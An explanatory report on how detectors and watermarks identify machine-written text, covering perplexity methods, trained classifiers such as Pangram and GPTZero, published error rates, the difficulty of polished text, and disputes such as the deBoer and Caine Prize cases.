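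Polished text widens the gap between the estimates, because the mixture method almost ignores proofreading while Visokay and colleagues count any page that a model revised. Huang and colleagues trained a second detector to distinguish human, polished and generated text. It classified up to 31.1% of short passages from recent arXiv papers as generated in a single month, and never more than 1.1% as polished. Huang and colleagues conclude that authors now commonly go beyond polishing. But each polished example in the detector's training data came from a single rewrite, so the detector may classify a draft as generated if its author revised it many times with a model.

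The choice of detector matters most for technical writing. When Huang and colleagues tested Pangram on proofs written by leading models and extracted from PDF files, it recognised only 32% of them under its own labels, compared with 69% of the ordinary prose from the same kind of paper. If models had written 20% of the proofs in a collection, Pangram would have flagged about 6.5% of all the proofs. A low Pangram count in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians write without models.

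The estimated share of press release text drafted with language models stopped rising around the end of 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that everyone who wanted to use a model may already have been doing so, or that newer models had become harder to recognise. The growth of model-written text on the web since then favours the second explanation, though web pages and press releases are different kinds of writing. A mixture estimate based on adjectives common in model output in 2023 will miss more text as models drop those words, so researchers need to remeasure the word frequencies for each new generation of models.

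### Mistakes and missing disclosures

A high share of machine-written text doesn't mean a high share of errors. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether proofs were correct and compared its verdicts with their detectors' flags. The detectors flagged correct machine proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and they flagged none of the incorrect human proofs. They were responding to how the proofs were written, so their 17.6% figure for mathematics doesn't measure how many of those proofs fail.

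Heavily machine-written submissions to *Organization Science* did worse with editors, but the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same authors. This may reflect authors with weaker papers relying on models more, rather than models making the papers weaker.

Estimates of machine text don't show how much of it is undisclosed, because researchers have to look for disclosures separately. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram labelled 9.1% of recent articles as machine-written or mixed. The researchers read a sample by hand and found that only 4% of the articles disclosed any help from AI. In *JAMA Network Open*, few authors disclosed using a model, and the detector flagged only 40% of the papers by those who did. Some of the disclosing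 authors whose papers weren't flagged may have used a model too lightly for the detector to pick up, so subtracting disclosures from flags would not give the number of authors who hid their use.

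## How do automatic detectors work, and how well do they recognise fully generated text?

Many of the newest estimates of machine writing come from detectors such as Pangram, which classify texts one at a time. Older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The most accurate ones today are classifiers trained on many examples to tell human writing from machine writing. Watermarking instead requires the company that runs a language model to leave a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words.

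### Predictability

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it can also score a text that someone else wrote. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of N words, let p₁ be the probability of the first word, p₂ the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. Then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the five words of "The sample was too small" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.001. The perplexity is the fifth root of 1 divided by that product, or about 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. "The sample was suspiciously tidy" starts with the same three words, but the model might give "suspiciously" a probability of 0.001 and "tidy" 0.01. The product is then 0.0000001 and the perplexity about 25.

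Language models mostly produce likely words, so their text tends to be predictable, or low in perplexity. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

Perplexity also depends on the subject. A model's story about a beekeeper on Neptune will contain unusual words, while a chemist's description of a routine procedure will be very predictable. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two free detectors from 2024, correct for this by comparing how predictable a text's words are with how predictable the words a model would generate in the same place are.

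Fast-DetectGPT compares each word with its alternatives. If a model gives "small" a probability of 50% and "short" and "noisy" 25% each, choosing one of the less likely words is stronger evidence about the writer than it would be in a sentence where every word was unlikely. The program takes the logarithm of the actual word's probability and subtracts the average log probability of the words the model itself would choose at that point. It then adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread. A high score means that the text tends to use likelier words than the alternatives, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

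Binoculars uses two closely related models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity, a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Suppose the two logarithms are 2.4 and 3.2 for the machine-written Neptune story, and both are 1.6 for the chemist's procedure. Perplexity alone would make the procedure look more machine-written than the story. The ratios are 0.75 for the story and 1.0 for the procedure, so Binoculars would correctly rate the story as more likely to be machine-written.

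These corrections help, but not enough to justify accusing anyone. When Saha and colleagues tested detectors on peer reviews, they set the thresholds of the three free ones so that none flagged any human review in a calibration set. The best of these, Fast-DetectGPT, found only 70% of the fully generated reviews. The researchers then gave the scoring model the paper under review, since reviewers who use a chatbot usually give it the paper. This improved detection but also raised the false positive rates, perhaps because human reviews repeat a paper's terms too.

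Such methods mainly misclassify human writers whose prose is predictable. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes an earlier test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. A text that the scoring model has memorised, such as a famous speech, also has low perplexity whoever wrote it.

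### Training on matched pairs

Developers train a classifier by showing it many texts labelled as human or machine and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, so they don't need a formula for what makes a text machine-like. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the machine examples were essays on leadership, the classifier could get the right answers by recognising the subject. To avoid this, Pangram's developers have a language model write a new text on the same topic as a human one, as Ronacher explains. For example, they would pair a human restaurant review with a machine-written review of the same restaurant, so that the most useful remaining differences are in the writing.

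Most such pairs are easy to tell apart, and after a few examples of one kind, the classifier gains little from more. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a remedy from computer vision called hard negative mining. The developers run the trained classifier over large collections of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly flags. They add these texts and machine-written counterparts to the training set, then train again. Pangram says that several rounds of this brought its false positive rate close to zero.

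According to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the developers also weighted and calibrated the classifier to make false positives (human text flagged as machine-written) five times less likely than false negatives (machine text missed).

Sources classify GPTZero differently. The research organisation Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Saha and colleagues list it among the classifiers trained on human texts and their machine-written counterparts. It may use both methods.

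A general chatbot can also act as a detector when asked who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested ten models this way, on both the prose and the ideas behind it. The best models raised few false alarms. More capable models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between the detection results and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

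### From windows to a verdict

Pangram 3.1 could process 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) at once, so most letters to journals fitted in a single window. It first cut longer documents into overlapping windows of equal size and scored each one. Where neighbouring windows had conflicting scores or a score was uncertain, it scored smaller windows around that point to find the boundary. It then assigned the scores to individual sentences and grouped neighbouring sentences with similar scores. Finally, it merged similar groups and removed outliers.

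The result is accurate to about 75 words, so if a company report contains one machine-written sentence between two human ones, Pangram 3.1 may label the whole passage as AI-assisted but can't identify which sentence is machine-written. Pangram reports that the version before 3.3 also made errors on machine-written documents of over 2,000 words, sometimes labelling the later parts as human.

Someone still has to combine the window labels into a figure for the document. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written". Suppose a report has eight windows, of which Pangram labels two as AI-generated and one as lightly AI-assisted. That rule gives a figure of 37.5%, while counting only the AI-generated windows gives 25%. Neither percentage is the probability that a machine wrote the report.

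Longer documents also give a detector more chances to make a mistake. The book study classifies a book as "no AI text" only if Pangram flags none of its windows, and cites a false positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 300 windows, about 11% of books written entirely by humans would have at least one flag. Almost none would cross the study's 25% threshold for "substantial" AI text. Saha and colleagues warn that errors within a document may not be independent, because a writer whose style triggers one false flag may trigger many.

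### Estimating the extent of editing

Since version 3.0, Pangram has used a method called EditLens to estimate how much a machine changed a text. The developers have language models edit human texts, some lightly and others heavily, and measure how far each edited version is from its original. The classifier learns to estimate that distance from the edited version alone, since a user who checks a letter doesn't have the writer's first draft.

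*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as frequent. EditLens can detect such words because it takes the text itself as input, but the study's 14 measures of style did not capture them.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and its meaning depends on the version. In the open version that this study used, a text below 0.16 counts as human and one above 0.63 as machine-generated, with edited text in between. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for human text at 0.25 and starts the AI label at 0.75, with two levels of assistance in between. A score of 0.2 would therefore mean "edited" in the open version and "human" in Pangram 3.3. Pangram has released the open models with their training data and code, so outsiders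 can examine this part of the system.

Emi and colleagues also apply the label for fully generated text to human drafts that a model has rewritten so heavily that they consider it the primary author. Under that definition, a high score for the letter that Shigeki Matsubara wrote and told ChatGPT to "edit" would not necessarily be an error.

### Watermarks

A language model often has several good options for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and the model normally uses a random number to choose. The watermark described in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) instead uses a secret key and the last few words to make the choice. The text looks normal and contains no hidden characters, but someone with the key can work out which words the watermark favoured at each point and count how many of them appear.

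Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the test with a 55-word paragraph that has eight places where another word would have fitted. Seven of the eight words used match the key, whereas about four would match by chance in ordinary text. If each word has an even chance of matching, seven or more matches occur in 9 of 256 cases, or 3.5% of the time, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. In a text ten times as long with the same proportion of matches, 70 of 80, the probability of at least that many matches by chance would be about one in 600 billion.

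That calculation assumes that the matches are independent, which isn't true when phrases repeat. A word that matches the key once will match it again whenever it follows the same context, so a press release that repeats a slogan ten times could produce ten matches from one coincidence. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) therefore counts each combination of context and word only once when it tests one of the best-known watermarks.

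Google's method, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). It combines the key with the previous four tokens to give every possible next token a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing coins. In a one-round tournament, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities, and the one with the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. In a three-round tournament, eight candidates compete, and each round has its own set of 0s and 1s. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

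The detector recalculates these numbers for the tokens in a text and takes their average, which should be about 0.5 if there is no watermark. In the first round, the average rises according to how much choice the model had. If the two candidates are different words, at least one has a 1 in three cases out of four. If they are the same word, the chance remains one in two. The expected value is therefore

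0.5 + 0.25 × (probability that the two candidates differ)

When two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time and the expected value is 0.625. It falls to 0.5 when only one word is possible, and the watermark then leaves no trace. Watermarks are therefore weak in mathematics, computer code and lists of facts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection in code was barely better than chance.

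Watermarking depends on the model's maker, who has to build the watermark into the step where the model chooses words and then either share the key or run the detector for others. Anthropic's key can't be used to detect text from Gemini, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. The ICML 2026 conference avoided this dependence by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, but that works only when the person checking controls what the model reads.

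Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this, and three large companies have announced watermarks for text.

| Company | Where the watermark applies | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for the deployed system |
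| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in stages from October 2026; optional for API customers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic has also added the watermark to many older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 among them, but warns that changing certain settings can make the mark unreliable in those models.

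OpenAI uses its own watermarking method, textGrain. Watermarking with a fixed key makes a model's answers to the same question more alike, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that textGrain preserves some of the randomness to reduce this repetition. This weakens the signal. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's results for passages about psychology. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. Many letters to editors are long enough for the 95% rate, but many posts and short statements are not.

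Pangram's reported error rates are much lower than these. The advantage of a watermark is that its false positive rate comes mainly from a probability calculation, so it doesn't depend on whether the developers collected a representative sample of human writing. However, Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can inspect the settings, the handling of the keys or the calibration of the detectors.

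A detected watermark shows that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words, which a classifier can't show. But Anthropic states that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the entire original. A missing watermark is weak evidence of human writing, because the text may come from another company's model or be too short for a watermark to be detected.

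### The makers' accuracy figures

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram 4 is six times the size of the previous version and produces one-fourteenth as many false positives.

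The report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. A detector with the two error rates above would have an AUROC of at least 0.9966 on the same texts, so the AUROC and the error rates must describe different sets of texts or different scores.

A detector's average error rate also depends on the kinds of text in the test. Masrour and colleagues break down the results for Pangram 3.3 across about 474,000 human texts. The false positive rate was 0.01% for biomedical papers, 0.02% for academic writing and 0.49% for poetry. Poems made up less than 3% of the texts but produced about a third of the false positives. The rate was 0.17% for academic writing that had gone through Google Translate, but that was a single error in 600 texts. None of the categories consists of letters to editors, corporate replies or executives'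 posts.

Pangram's developers warn that lists, instructions, reference sections, templates and dense equations cause more false positives than ordinary prose. An editor checking a letter should therefore remove the references first, and should paste in the text because uploading a PDF can introduce other errors.

### What outside tests found

Saha and colleagues used 3,499 human peer reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had seven models review the same papers. The machine reviews in the figures below came from prompts that contained no human opinions. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers and 297 passages that three recent models wrote from short, plain prompts. Visokay and colleagues, who estimated the share of machine text on the web, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 older pages.

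| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Pangram | 0% | 1.7% |
| | GPTZero | 1% | 4.2% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.2% | 30% |
| Epoch AI, blogs, fiction and science | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* | Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 3.3% |
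| Visokay and colleagues, older web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | Not measured |

The best commercial detectors rarely flag wholly human text and find nearly all plainly generated text in English. They do worse on text that a model polished or that someone disguised, which the table doesn't cover. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction.

Finding no false positives in 495 passages can't confirm a rate as low as Pangram's 0.0041%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of that size would have about a 5% chance of finding none. Epoch's passages also came in groups of about five by the same author, which further weakens the evidence. To confirm Pangram's rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 73,000 independent human texts with no false positives.

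The web test comes closest, with two errors in 20,100 pages. That rate of 0.01% is more than double Pangram's figure, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance. The open version of Pangram flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. A report that someone "ran Pangram" on a text therefore means little without the name of the version.

The miss rates match the maker's less closely. In the test that also used chatbots as detectors, Pangram 4.1 missed 3.3% of fully machine-written documents. That is still low, but it is about ten times the share that Glickenhaus and colleagues reported for Pangram 4 on a different set of texts. Pangram has more trouble with languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 recognised only 71% of the machine texts in their non-English benchmarks.

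These results are much better than those of a few years ago. A widely cited 2023 paper tested 14 tools, not including Pangram, and judged them neither accurate nor reliable, according to the news site Indicator. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested newer commercial detectors in a University of Chicago study. They found that Pangram had "essentially zero false positive rates and false negative rates" on medium-length and long passages, as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), a critique of detectors, accepts that such accuracy is possible on a test collection, but objects to treating a detector's percentage as a measurement of where any text came from, whatever the context.

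### Old texts in the training data

To measure false positives, researchers need texts that certainly contain no machine writing, and the simplest choice is text from before ChatGPT. Developers need the same kind of text to train their detectors. Saha and colleagues took their human reviews from PeerRead, a public collection, and acknowledge that Pangram and GPTZero may have been trained on it. If so, the false positive rates of 0% and 1% could partly reflect the detectors' earlier exposure to these reviews.

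Hard negative mining makes this more likely to matter. The developers look for human texts that their classifier wrongly flags and train it on them, so it may stop flagging a public text but might still flag a similar unpublished one. Published tests have the same weakness. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native speakers that older detectors often misclassified, but anyone could have trained on those essays. Masrour and colleagues themselves warn against relying on public benchmarks for this reason.

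A blog post, *Scanning for Pangram errors*, describes the worst case as a program that labels every old text it recognises as human and everything else as AI. Its author tested for this by scanning printed books that a detector is unlikely to have seen, because they had no digital edition on Amazon or the Internet Archive. Users would soon notice a program that flagged every new human text as AI, but partial memorisation would be harder to spot.

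Admissions essays offer a similar safeguard, because applicants send them to a university and seldom publish them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT's release and found very low false positive rates for the label "AI". Counting the label "mixed" as well raised Pangram's rate considerably. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. An institution that treats "mixed" as a positive result therefore can't rely on the false positive rates its vendor advertises for "AI".

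The older web pages were public, so Pangram 4 may have been trained on some of them. But Visokay and colleagues drew them at random from 30 crawls of the web, and Pangram would have had to memorise a very large part of the web to classify nearly all of them correctly from memory alone. Training on old human text also can't explain why detectors recognise new machine text. Epoch AI generated its machine passages for the test, so no detector could have been trained on them.

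Even a flawless test on old texts measures only how often a detector flags writing from before ChatGPT. Some people have since picked up the models' vocabulary, and their unaided writing may look more machine-like. Measuring the false positive rate for them would require new texts that researchers had watched them write without a model.

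## Where does detection break down?

The best commercial detectors seldom confuse text written entirely by a person with text generated entirely by a model. But many letters, reviews and company replies fall between the two, because a person wrote a draft and a model reworded it. Journals and conferences often permit such polishing but forbid machine-written content, so to enforce the rule they need a detector that can tell polished text from generated text.

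### Polished peer reviews

Saha and colleagues assembled 50,156 peer reviews to test whether detectors can do this. They combined human reviews from before ChatGPT with machine reviews at four levels of model involvement. At the first level, the model received only the paper and the conference's guidelines. At the second, it also received general advice on reviewing. At the third, it received the main points of a human review and had to elaborate on them. At the fourth, polishing, it received a human review without the paper and was told to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the structure, meaning and technical content. The researchers discarded any polished review that was more than 25% longer than its original, in case the model had added material. The collection also includes 2,000 reviews disguised to evade detection. Such disguise lowers detection rates by amounts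 that vary between studies.

The table shows the share of reviews that each detector classified as machine-written. It covers the human reviews and the harder part of the collection, which five models wrote from varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero also have a "Mixed" label, which counts as human here. The log-likelihood detector measures only how predictable a text is.

| Detector | Generated from the paper | Generated with reviewing advice | Expanded from human points | Polished | Human |
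|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

Binoculars and the log-likelihood detector almost never label a review as generated when the reviewer only used a language model to polish it, but they miss most generated reviews. Pangram and GPTZero catch nearly all generated reviews, but wrongly label about one in 30 polished reviews as fully machine-written. Saha and colleagues read the wrongly labelled reviews and confirmed that the language models had not added technical content.

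Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, which had more than 75,000 reviews. The total would be that high only if every reviewer had polished their text with a model. If half had, it would be about half as large.

The two commercial detectors have similar error rates in the table but classify polished reviews very differently. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". A conference that forbids all use of language models could therefore catch most polished reviews with GPTZero but miss most of them with Pangram.

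When models expanded a person's points into reviews, Pangram labeled only 5.8% of the reviews "Mixed" and nearly all the rest "AI". The label depended on the sentences, which the model had written, even though the person had supplied the judgments.

The risk of being wrongly flagged, for a reviewer who follows the rules, also depends on which model they use. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, a Chinese open model. GPTZero's rates for the same two models were 1.3% and 9.2%. Machine translation and personalised prompts led to error rates similar to those for ordinary polishing, but light corrections like Grammarly's did not.

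The wording of the prompt matters even more. Pangram labelled around 20% of polished reviews "AI" when the prompt left room for the model to add its own criticisms. The more often a prompt led to added content, the more often Pangram flagged the results. Some of the flagged reviews did break the rules, although the reviewer may have intended only to fix the English.

### A much higher figure for edited abstracts

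*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) reports far more flags on edited text. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–15, before people could have used a chatbot, and the rest from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract in three ways, and Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored the results. A score of at least 0.50 out of 1 counted as a flag.

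| What Gemini worked from | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting (the original) | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| The abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| The abstract and the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| The article only | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues treat the second row as the kind of light editing that many guidelines allow. Its figures are 11 to 26 times as high as those of Saha and colleagues for polished reviews. Much of the difference comes from what each team asked the model to do. Karr and colleagues told Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. They didn't restrict it to correcting grammar, so it could replace most of an author's sentences and still follow the instructions. Saha and colleagues asked for the content and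 structure to stay the same and discarded reviews that grew too long. The abstracts are closer to the letter that Shigeki Matsubara asked ChatGPT simply to edit, which detectors then scored at 89% or more.

The two teams also counted differently. Saha and colleagues gave reviewers the benefit of the doubt by treating "Mixed" as human. If they had counted it as a flag, they would have flagged 25% of polished reviews with Pangram and 90% with GPTZero. That choice could explain the whole gap between the studies for GPTZero, but not for Pangram, because 25% is still far below 64%.

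Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of recent edited abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8%, so most of them scored above 0.6. Other differences between the two studies may have contributed, but their effects can't be separated. The abstracts averaged about 180 words and the reviews about 350, the detector versions were different, and Gemini's rewriting may be easier to recognise than other models'. Pangram flagged 5.3% of the reviews polished by the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times its rate for GPT-5.

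The risk of being flagged is probably closer to 3% for someone who asks a model only to correct a letter's grammar, but it could be closer to 64–80% for someone who asks for a better version. Many journals would class both requests as language editing.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule on AI use. Under a ban on all AI use, flags on edited abstracts would be correct. Pangram separated the edited abstracts of 2013–15 from their originals very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 out of 1. Karr and colleagues write that the detectors respond to "traces of model intervention in the wording, not ownership of the ideas".

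### A flagged passage in a cleared essay

The amount of text submitted can also change a detector's result. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes how a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post from about a year earlier. The reader cited a section of about 300 words that Pangram had labelled 100% AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer, who states that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes, paid for a licence and submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram labelled it 100% human, again with high confidence. He then cut the section into smaller pieces, and Pangram labelled those human as well.

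Scoring text in windows can produce this result. If someone submits 300 words alone, the classifier scores only those words. When the same words appear inside the essay, the classifier scores them together with about 450 others, in a window of roughly 750 words.

Suppose a detector flags any window of text that scores at least 5 points. Every 100 words of a suspicious section add 2 points, and every 100 words of the surrounding essay subtract 1. A window containing only the 300-word section scores 6 points, so the detector flags it. If the window also includes 450 words of the surrounding essay, the score falls to 1.5. A window containing only 100 words of the section scores 2. The detector would classify both of these last two windows as human-written.

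A real classifier doesn't add up points so simply, but it also has more evidence in a longer passage, and the surrounding text can affect its result. Pangram 3.1 removed outliers as its last step, so a single suspicious stretch in a long human essay could also be dropped from the result. This explanation is inferred from how one version worked, and nobody has confirmed that it applies to deBoer's essay.

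The three verdicts are still inconsistent, whoever wrote the section, which shows that "high confidence" applies only to the text as submitted. If deBoer wrote every word, Pangram's high-confidence verdict on the section was wrong. He can't prove that he did, because the post is too recent for its date to rule out a chatbot.

DeBoer also complains that implausibly many of Pangram's results are exactly 0% or 100%, and that readers mistake 100% for a measure of certainty when it is the share of the text that Pangram labels as machine-written. Short texts may explain part of this pattern. If a letter fits in one window and Pangram gives the whole window one label, the share can only be 0% or 100%.

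Flags like the one on deBoer's section appear to be rare. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) describes a search for them in old posts and comments on LessWrong, a forum that uses Pangram to screen new users' submissions. The test covered 1,226 passages from before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to set off the detector. Their median length was 320 words, close to the length of deBoer's section. Pangram flagged none of them, even as AI-assisted. Given the sample size, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400, and Pangram may have trained on some of these public posts.

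Detection is less reliable on very short texts. According to company figures cited in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026), Pangram has a false positive rate of about 0.02% and a false negative rate of about 1.5% on texts of 50 to 99 words. Both are more than four times the overall rates for Pangram 4. Whitcomb also tested 80,000 words of his own unpublished writing, mostly from two novels he had finished years before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of it. This is a useful check because Pangram can't have trained on unpublished novels, although it covers only one person's style.

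A low false positive rate offers less protection to a writer whose critics can choose which passage to test. A 5,000-word essay has about 16 sections of 300 words, so someone who has published 300 such essays has 4,800 sections. If each section had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 38%. A critic who found a flagged section could present it without mentioning the others.

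Requiring flags on many windows makes an accusation safer, but how much safer depends on whether the detector's errors are independent. Saha and colleagues point out that most of their reviews fitted into one window, so their 3% false-positive rate applies to windows, not whole papers. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging more than half the windows in a polished 20-window paper would be about two in a trillion. If the detector reacted to the author's polished style the same way in every window, it would flag all of them or none, and the chance would still be 3%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, but Saha and colleagues have no evidence on where.

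### A machine's argument in a person's words

Polishing combines a person's ideas with a machine's wording. Ronacher tried the reverse after Pangram had flagged David Sacks's reply to Dario Amodei. He gave Claude Opus 5 an outline of Sacks's post, Amodei's essay and a statement by Sam Altman, and asked for a post of up to 350 words. Pangram rated the result 100% AI. He then rewrote every paragraph without a model, keeping the general structure and ideas but leaving no sentence the same. Similarity checkers found about 50% overlap between the two texts. He used a model at the end only to correct typing errors.

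One could defend calling the rewritten post human, because Ronacher composed the sentences, or AI, because much of the argument came from a model. For example, Opus wrote that pacing the frontier "is also margin repair", and Ronacher reworded this as "is also about your margins". But the suggestion that the AI companies would profit from slowing down was already in the outline, which a model had helped him extract from Sacks's post.

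The rewritten version also keeps the order of the paragraphs and the run of sentences beginning "stop pretending". A classifier trained on whole passages might respond to such patterns as well as to individual words, so rewriting every sentence doesn't necessarily remove everything it has learned to recognise. To measure which of these features a detector relies on, researchers would need many machine drafts, rewritten by many people to different degrees, rather than a single post.

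The larger experiments show that the source of the ideas has little influence on the label. When Saha and colleagues had models expand human reviewers' points, Pangram labeled over 92% of the results "AI", almost as many as when no person had contributed an opinion. An executive who dictates five good arguments to a chatbot can therefore get the same score as one who asks it to come up with the arguments itself.

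### Formal English and the charge of bias

In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, early detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written but classified native speakers' essays far more accurately. The non-native speakers' essays were flagged because their limited vocabulary made their prose predictable. Pangram 3.3 flags none of the same essays, though it may have been trained on them.

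The charge of bias returned in 2026, this time over formal English rather than simple English. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* discusses Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer in the United States. His agents withdrew a crime novel that had reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI to write the book and says racial bias shaped the response.

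The essay argues that schools in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and other former British colonies taught generations of students to value correctness, structure and formal composition. A Nigerian graduate may write "whilst" or "kindly" where an American would write "while" or "please", and readers or software may mistake this careful style for a machine's. The essay adds that universities require foreign students to master standard English and may then treat that mastery as suspicious.

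Human readers sometimes mistake a person's writing for a chatbot's. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' (2025), in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, recalls working for days on a proposal and then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". He accepts that his prose resembles a chatbot's in its balanced sentences and transitional phrases. However, he is describing a person's impression, and a modern classifier may not label his prose as machine-written.

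Whitcomb reports that the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024, when chatbots were less common, and it flagged none of them. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and much more steeply in 2025 and 2026. If the magazine's formal style had caused the flags, they should have appeared in the older articles too. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of no flags among 150 articles would be only about one in 2,000. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine. Doing so could have trained the detector to pass those articles.

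This is good evidence against the claim that Pangram mistakes formal African English for machine prose. It is weaker on other points because the sample comes from a single magazine and can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%, and because the statement about the training data comes from the company that sells the detector. The later rise shows that the articles changed, most likely because contributors began using language models, but it doesn't show whether the models drafted the articles or edited them. Pangram also flagged the essay about Falade, and Whitcomb treats that as a sign of fraud. The flag is evidence about the essay's wording, but the strength of the essay's argument about how institutions should treat writers doesn't depend on who wrote the sentences.

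In October 2026 the dispute reached the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified all of that year's winning story, "The Blue Fighter", as machine-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. The winner, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, a review opened on 11 October and the award stands. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the review included interviews with Kundizeza and an analysis of the metadata of his drafts.

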